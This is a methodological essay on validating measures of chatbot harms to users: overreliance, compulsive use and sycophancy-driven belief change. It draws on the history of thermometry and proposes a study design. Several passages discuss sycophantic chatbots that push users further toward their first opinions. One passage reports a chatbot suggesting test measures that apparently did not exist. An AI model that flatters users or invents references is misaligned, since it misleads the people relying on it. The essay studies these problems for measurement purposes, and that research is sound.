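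Yu and colleagues tried to better estimate the effects on people with a trial benchmark on mental health advice for American teenagers. They combined the quality of models' replies with estimates of how many teenagers seek such advice, which chatbots they use, and how common and severe each problem is. For suicide attempts that led to injury, they rated the potential harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

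Both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, and the difference between them comes mainly from the estimated share of teenagers who use each company's chatbot, 59% for OpenAI's and 3% for Anthropic's. This difference is useful for deciding where to act first, but it is not evidence that one model treats a teenager worse than the other.

The quality ratings are also uncertain. A language model graded the replies, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. Most disagreements arose where the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words, and teenagers often talk about self-harm indirectly. Yu and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate how many people come to harm.

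### How often evaluators take each step

The table covers evaluations of AI models, not questionnaires for users. "Not found" means none of the work described so far includes the step, though companies may have taken it without publishing the results. The nearest rival is the attribute, other than the one being measured, that is most likely to explain a score. For example, reasoning ability may explain accuracy on BBQ. Stability means a score has the same meaning across user groups and successive models.

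| Step | How common | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Define the construct | Usual | Bean and colleagues found definitions in 78.2% of benchmark papers, though many were contested. In Yu and colleagues' review, 38% of safety benchmarks based definitions or measures on an outside standard. |
| Name and test the nearest rival | Occasional | Researchers developed over-refusal benchmarks to complement refusal benchmarks. Anthropic reports "wet blanket" responses as well as sycophancy. |
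| Review the content | Occasional | OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts. Only 34% of safety benchmarks state which risks they omit. |
| Use a second method | Occasional | 35.2% of benchmark papers include a comparison with similar benchmarks, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Keough checked sycophancy scales against human ratings. |
| Test discriminant validity | Occasional for benchmarks in general; not found for harms to users | Desai and colleagues compared 48 benchmarks, none of them about sycophancy, overreliance or dependence. |
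| Link scores to human outcomes | Not found | Yu and colleagues estimated teenagers' exposure to poor replies, not the resulting harm. No experiment has compared several models' sycophancy scores with their effects on users. |
| Check stability across groups and model versions | Occasional | Desai and colleagues got similar results for models released before and after October 2024. Caban cites a comparison of simulated and real users across dialects. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different system cards. |

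## Whether validation must come before measurement

Companies already publish scores for harms to users without testing whether those scores are distinct from scores for neighbouring problems. The case for validating first rests on three premises:

- A score can guide action only if we know what it measures.
- Researchers can test whether a harm is distinct from its nearest rivals before anyone relies on the score.
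- Acting on a misnamed score costs more than waiting for the test.

Each of the three premises has exceptions, and these affect which uses of a score for overreliance, dependence or sycophancy-driven belief change have to wait for validation. If the premises had no exceptions, nobody should use such a score until researchers had validated it.

### Testing the premises

Some actions don't require anyone to know what a score measures. If a chatbot tells a test user to stop taking prescribed medicine, its developers can fix the reply without deciding whether it was sycophantic. If a questionnaire called "AI dependence" predicts which students will fail their exams, a university can use it to decide whom to contact, even if it measures loneliness instead. But the university couldn't use it to decide what to offer them, because a limit on chatbot use might help a student who can't stop but take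 away a lonely student's only company. Validation does have to come first when someone has to choose a remedy, or wants to claim that one model causes less dependence than another.

Validation cannot come before all measurement, because researchers have to collect two sets of scores before they can correlate them. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, describe a related chicken-and-egg problem in research on well-being. A correlation with money might be evidence that a measure of well-being works, but researchers also hope to use the measure to learn whether money improves well-being. Researchers can still try out a measure before anyone bases a decision on it, as medical researchers do when they give a new blood test to volunteers whose treatment doesn't depend on the result.

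Whether a misnamed score does more harm than a delay depends on how people use the score. Suppose a company could change its chatbot in response to a high dependence score. The change would prevent 1,000 cases of harm a month if the score is valid, but cause 500 a month if it is misnamed, perhaps by cutting off people who were using the chatbot well. A validation study would take three months and give a clear answer, and the chatbot will be in use for a year.

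| Policy | If the score is valid | If the score is misnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the study, then act only if the score is valid | 9,000 cases prevented | No effect |
| Act now and never check | 12,000 cases prevented | 6,000 cases caused |
| Act now, run the study, and reverse the change if the score is misnamed | 12,000 cases prevented | 1,500 cases caused |

If p is the probability that the score is valid, acting without checking is better than waiting only if 12,000p − 6,000(1 − p) is more than 9,000p, which requires p to be above two-thirds. Acting while the study runs is better than waiting if p is above one-third. That threshold falls to about 5% if the change would cause only 50 cases a month when the score is invalid. The premise that validation must come first is therefore plausible for remedies that are hard to reverse or would do a lot of harm if the score is invalid, and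 weak for those that would do little harm and that a company can undo.

The example leaves out the risk of false reassurance. A company whose dependence score has improved may stop looking for a better remedy, even if its users are as dependent as before.

### The urgency argument

Ibrahim and colleagues accept that there is little evidence about how often people overrely on language models, but they argue that this does not show the problem is minor, since it is partly due to a lack of valid measures. They conclude that we should not wait for widespread cases, especially of slow harms such as deskilling and emotional dependence. They also expect overreliance to become harder to detect as models improve, because the remaining errors will be more convincing. Their argument seems stronger because companies replace their models so quickly.

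This is a good argument for acting early, but not for trusting unvalidated scores. If evidence is scarce because there are few valid measures, collecting more scores from invalid ones will not provide it. Evidence would also be scarce if the harm were rare, and only a valid measure could distinguish between these two explanations.

Companies can take some precautions without any score. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models express their uncertainty and that interfaces add an extra click before important decisions. These changes cost companies little and are easy to reverse. But they also argue that regulation can't work without precise metrics for when and where overreliance occurs. If a regulator fined companies based on a score that didn't measure what its name suggested, it could push the industry towards the wrong remedy.

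Frequent model releases are a reason to validate measures separately from models. Once researchers have validated an overreliance task on one model, they can reuse it on the next and run a smaller study to check that it still measures overreliance.

The amount of validation needed also depends on the claim. Ibrahim and colleagues analyzed an incident database and counted a report as overreliance only if three language models agreed, and one of the researchers checked the ratings. This reasonably supports the claim that such incidents occur. A claim that overreliance is becoming more common than emotional dependence would need evidence that the labels separate the two, and that people are equally likely to report each when it occurs.

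### Epistemic iteration

Physicists used thermometers long before they had a satisfactory theory of temperature. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) uses this history to explain epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on an imperfect earlier stage to improve on it. People first judged heat by touch, then built instruments that roughly agreed with touch, and eventually trusted the instruments over touch when the two disagreed. If physicists had refused to measure temperature until they knew exactly what it was, they might never have found out, and the same could be true of researchers studying overreliance.

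One of Chang's examples shows how repeated measurement can remove an error. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the temperature of the vessel affected the result. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the temperature of the mixture, bringing the vessel to that temperature and repeating the experiment.

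Suppose that the mixture alone would be at 60 degrees, that the vessel starts at 50, and that the vessel accounts for a fifth of the total heat capacity. The first reading is 58 (.8 × 60 + .2 × 50), the second 59.6 and the third 59.92. Each round multiplies the error by the vessel's share of the heat capacity:

next error = w × current error

An initial error of 10 degrees shrinks to .08 degrees in three rounds if w is .2, but only to about 8.6 degrees if w is .95, because each reading then mostly reflects the temperature the experimenter gave the vessel.

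Developers of AI dependence scales often borrow items from older addiction scales, then judge the new scale by its correlation with another scale of similar origin. This process can leave much of the original error in place. Repeated revision corrects a measure only if independent evidence, such as usage logs or experimental results, can contradict it. Overreliance researchers have done better. They recorded people's answers before showing them the AI's advice, which revealed that some people who agreed with wrong advice had already reached the same answer on their own and should not be counted as overrelying.

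Early thermometers also had an advantage that many AI scores lack. Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between the freezing and boiling points of water, as these readings from *Inventing Temperature* show.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The readings differ by as much as 24 degrees, but all three thermometers put the five temperatures in the same order. A physicist could use any of them to tell which of two baths was hotter, except close to freezing, where water contracts as it warms. Safety benchmarks that share a label, however, often rank the same two models in opposite orders. The history of thermometry therefore supports using rough measures in research, where others can find their faults, but gives less support for using them to rank companies' products.

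Researchers can also write down their expectations first and still iterate. Freiesleben recommends that they specify a nomological network before they build a benchmark, then revise either one if the results conflict with the network. Writing down even a provisional network lets researchers recognize when a result is unexpected.

### Validating without a standard

A new bathroom scale can be checked against an accurate one, but there is no accurate measure of AI dependence to check a new questionnaire against. Researchers can only compare it with other measures that may also be inaccurate. A disagreement wouldn't show which measure was wrong, and two measures could agree even if both were wrong.

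Physicists had the same difficulty. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they would have needed a thermometer they already knew to be accurate. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how the French physicist Victor Regnault partly solved this problem in the nineteenth century. He looked for the type of thermometer that gave the most consistent readings from one instrument to another, because a single situation can't have several different temperatures. This did not prove that the most consistent type was accurate. Regnault could always have varied another detail of the instruments, and at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

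Researchers can apply Regnault's test to harms from AI without a reference standard, for example by checking whether overreliance tasks on different topics rank the same people similarly.

Consistent results are necessary but not enough, since ten near-copies of a bad questionnaire will also agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a common view that measurement requires results to agree across different instruments and settings, and the assumptions behind those results to fit what is already known about the quantity. The second requirement helps ensure that the instruments measure the intended quantity.

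Freiesleben thinks that when results conflict with expectations, language model researchers should usually suspect the benchmark before the theory, because benchmark design is still immature. This makes sense for reasoning, which psychologists have studied for decades. But theories of harm to chatbot users are only a few years old, so researchers should be as ready to doubt the concept as the questionnaire.

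These harms may not be quantities at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joel Michell's criticism that psychologists assume the attributes they study are quantities without seriously testing this. A score of 40 on a dependence scale may not represent twice as much dependence as a score of 20. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that some statistical models test the assumption indirectly. For many purposes, it is enough that higher scores mean more dependence, but a claim that a new model halves dependence needs stronger justification.

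### Causes and composites

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that validation research should study how an attribute causes differences in its scores, rather than follow the usual approach of studying its relations with other attributes. This follows from their causal account, on which a test is valid only if the attribute causes those differences. People trust a thermometer because they understand why heat makes the liquid expand, and correlations between its readings and ice cream sales would add little. For a dependence questionnaire, the equivalent would be an explanation of how a user's loss of control leads them to tick "strongly agree".

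This objection is right that correlations alone can't establish what a score measures. But a study of the process that produces the scores also has to identify the attribute that starts it. Suppose loneliness leads people to choose high answers on a dependence questionnaire. A real attribute then causes the scores, so the questionnaire is a valid measure of loneliness, mislabeled as a measure of dependence. To discover this, researchers would have to compare loneliness with dependence, preferably by changing one while holding the other constant.

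Correlations are still a useful first check. Freiesleben argues that if a causal structure exists, it will produce observable, systematic correlations. This is usually true, although two opposite effects can cancel out. A scale that lacks most of the correlations its theory predicts is a poor candidate for an expensive experiment.

The causal account excludes any harm that is a formative composite, because no single attribute causes its parts. Borsboom (2006) similarly argues that a principal component can't cause the observed scores, because it is a weighted sum of them. Yet composites such as the Apgar score are useful even though their parts need not correlate. A health agency could likewise define AI dependence as an index of lost sleep, lost skills and neglected friends.

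A harm defined as a composite index still needs validation. If an index of dependence includes lost sleep and neglected friends, researchers need a valid measure of lost sleep, and they have to justify including neglected friends but not wasted money. They also can't use the index to explain its own components, because "dependence makes people neglect their friends" would be partly true by definition.

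Composites can also overlap by design. Suppose an overreliance index and a dependence index each sum four uncorrelated parts with equal variance, and two of the parts appear in both. The indices will correlate .50 (2/4), whatever the relationship between the two harms. Researchers should therefore remove shared parts before they test whether two composites are distinct.

### What statistics cannot settle

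Alexandrova and Haybron think the logic of construct validation is sound, but that well-being researchers apply it too narrowly and avoid theory. One of their examples is PANAS, a widely used 20-item questionnaire about positive and negative moods. Its items cover feeling attentive and alert, but not joy, cheerfulness or sadness, which seem much more important to happiness. These are missing because its developers used factor analysis to shorten a long list of English mood words. The Conversational AI Dependence Scale may have lost important content in a similar way when "virtual intimacy" and "cognitive outsourcing", two of the most distinctive concerns about chatbots, did not emerge as factors.

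Correlations can't always show which of two measures is better. In a global survey that Alexandrova and Haybron discuss, people's evaluations of their lives were more closely related to material prosperity, while their feelings were more closely related to being treated with respect, having friends to count on, and choosing how to spend their time. Both patterns are plausible for a measure of well-being, so researchers need a view about what well-being is to choose between the two measures.

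Correlations can't establish whether a score for AI dependence measures harm, because that depends partly on which view of well-being is correct. Suppose a woman spends every evening with a companion chatbot, enjoys it and has no wish to stop. She may not be harmed if well-being consists of pleasant feelings, but if it requires relationships with other people, she may be harmed without knowing it.

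Alexandrova and Haybron propose that researchers also assess a measure's normative validity, which is how well it reflects what is important about the construct. Because philosophers disagree about well-being, they ask only that validation papers discuss normative validity and that a construct lose credibility if no theory of well-being makes it important.

Researchers should explain why a high score would be bad before they know which company's chatbot scores highest. This adds a step to validation but does not justify postponing it. Where reasonable people disagree about what makes a high score bad, researchers can report separate results, such as hours of chatbot use that people regret and hours taken from time with friends. They can then test statistically whether the two differ in practice, though not which matters more.

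### A study of the three harms

A study testing whether overreliance, dependence and sycophancy-driven belief change are distinct should begin with written definitions. *Knowing What We're Talking About* (Peters and Crutzen, 2024) proposes a format for these called a Decentralized Construct Taxonomy specification, which contains a comprehensive definition, matching instructions for research, and a unique identifier that other researchers can cite. Two papers that cite the same identifier should be using the same definition, which guards against the jingle fallacy. The format can't prevent the jangle fallacy, because two teams could publish nearly identical definitions under different identifiers, so researchers also need to name the nearest existing construct.

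"Dependence" is too broad for a single definition, so this study would cover only compulsive use.

| Harm | Definition | Exclusions | Nearest existing construct | Two methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Following an AI's wrong answer when a reasonable check would have revealed the error | Errors nobody could have spotted; correct answers copied unread | Following advice from any source | Errors planted in a task; a check of AI answers that people used in their own work |
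| Compulsive use | Continuing to use a chatbot after deciding to stop or cut down | Heavy use the person is happy with; needing help with a task; attachment | Problematic internet use | A questionnaire; usage logs from a week in which people planned not to use it |
| Sycophancy-driven belief change | Moving further towards one's first opinion with a sycophantic chatbot than with a neutral one | Changes in mood; justified updating | Confirmation bias | Ratings of confidence; bets on which answer is right |

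Sycophancy-driven belief change is a difference between two conditions, but researchers need a score for each person to correlate it with the other harms. They could get one by having everyone discuss some questions with a sycophantic chatbot and others with a neutral one, in random order. The questions should have known answers, so that researchers can distinguish distortion from justified updating.

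Such difference scores are often unreliable. If the two scores vary equally and have the same reliability, the reliability of the difference is:

(reliability of each score − correlation between the scores) / (1 − correlation between the scores)

If both scores have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .60, the difference between them has a reliability of only .50 (.20/.40). Each person would therefore need to discuss several questions with each chatbot.

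Researchers should predict the correlations before collecting data, because otherwise almost any moderate result can count as support. Alexandrova and Haybron describe how the developers of the Satisfaction with Life Scale compared it with interviewers' ratings of 53 elderly people. The correlation of .43 counted as support for the scale, although with so few people the true value could plausibly have been anywhere from about .18 to .63.

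*Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Advance Hypothesis-Driven Scale Validation* (Austin et al., 2025) describes a more rigorous example, a scale of truthful communication that other researchers tested against 32 measures. Experts predicted that it would correlate .58 with honesty, .10 with openness and −.48 with a tendency to bullshit. Among 525 people, the correlations were .61, .00 and −.45.

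Austin and colleagues also tested whether chatbots could make such predictions for nine scales and subscales. For eight of them, ChatGPT predicted the pattern of high and low correlations about as well as experts did. The exception was a patience scale, the only one with no relevant information publicly available online. This may be a coincidence, but some of the other results might have been in ChatGPT's training data.

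Predicting the right pattern of correlations is also not enough for discriminant validity, which depends on their size. ChatGPT predicted a correlation of .46 between general morality and authoritarian views on raising children, while experts predicted .05 and the actual figure was .10. For truthful communication, its predictions were significantly less accurate than the experts' for 66% of the measures and more accurate for 9%. It suggested 32 measures for testing that scale, but eight had problems, and two of those apparently did not exist. The study used GPT-4o, and newer models may do better. Chatbots are probably useful for a first draft, which people who know the subject should then correct.

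Researchers studying AI harms might predict a correlation of .20 between overreliance and compulsive use, .40 between overreliance and following a human adviser's wrong answers, and .60 between compulsive use of chatbots and problematic internet use. They should also state which results would count as failure. They could then measure each harm by both methods and compare the results with these predictions.

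The next step is an experiment that tries to change one harm at a time. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups:

- One group sees which planted errors they accepted and how they could have caught them. This should reduce overreliance.
- Another installs a lock that closes the chatbot at an hour they choose, which should reduce compulsive use.
- Another practises asking the same question from the opposite point of view, which should reduce sycophancy-driven belief change.
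- A comparison group continues as before.

Afterwards, everyone repeats all the measures, with the lock switched off so that it can't directly reduce use during the test. If practice in asking questions from the opposite side also made people accept fewer planted errors, overreliance and sycophancy-driven belief change might both come from a failure to question answers.

The study has to be large because it must show that some effects are absent or very small. Researchers would need about 430 people in each of four groups, or roughly 1,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of ruling out an unintended effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations if the true effect is zero. This is feasible, since one three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots had 1,364 participants.

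A month later, the researchers would measure real outcomes. For overreliance, they could count factual errors in submitted work. For compulsive use, they could ask a housemate or relative about missed obligations. For belief change, they could check whether people acted on a false belief, for example by turning down a chance to withdraw a losing bet. Adding each score should improve the prediction of its outcome over using the nearest existing construct alone, after correction for measurement error.

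The researchers should also decide in advance what they will do with each result.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The two methods for a harm hardly agree, even after correction for measurement error | Stop using the general name and report each score under the name of its procedure |
| A harm is almost perfectly correlated with an existing construct, the same interventions change both, and it adds no prediction | Merge it with the existing construct |
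| Two harms are highly correlated, but an intervention changes only one | Keep both names and report the correlation |
| A harm's parts are weakly correlated but predict an important outcome together | Report a composite along with the score for each part |
| A harm has no distinctive correlations, responds to no intervention and predicts nothing | Drop it |

Researchers should not merge or drop a construct on the basis of a single study, because a weak intervention or a poor measure could also explain its result. But if a second study with different measures finds the same result, they would need a new argument for keeping the name.

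### Steps cheap enough to come first

In a week or two, a small team could probably write the definitions and exclusions, name the nearest existing construct, explain why a high score would be harmful, and predict the main correlations. None of this requires participants, so it should be done before an evaluation even when the evaluation is urgent.

A few statistical checks on model-side scores also take little effort. Freiesleben points out that it is much easier to give one language model many additional tests than to test the same people on many constructs. Before publishing a ranking, the makers of a sycophancy benchmark could run it on models that already have scores for reasoning and medical knowledge, and have people grade a sample of the answers.

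Comparing two measurement methods in human participants takes longer, and should come before anyone presents a score as a general measure of a harm to users. The experiment and the follow-up are the most expensive steps. They can run alongside cheap, reversible precautions, but should come before a company claims to have reduced the harm or a regulator sets a legal limit.

Until a measure has been validated, evaluators can name its score after the procedure that produced it. The statement "People accepted 60% of the planted errors in a medical task" will remain true whatever researchers later decide about overreliance. This approach resembles an old view that each type of thermometer defines its own standard of temperature. That view is unsatisfying as a theory of temperature, but it works well as a rule for labelling new scores.
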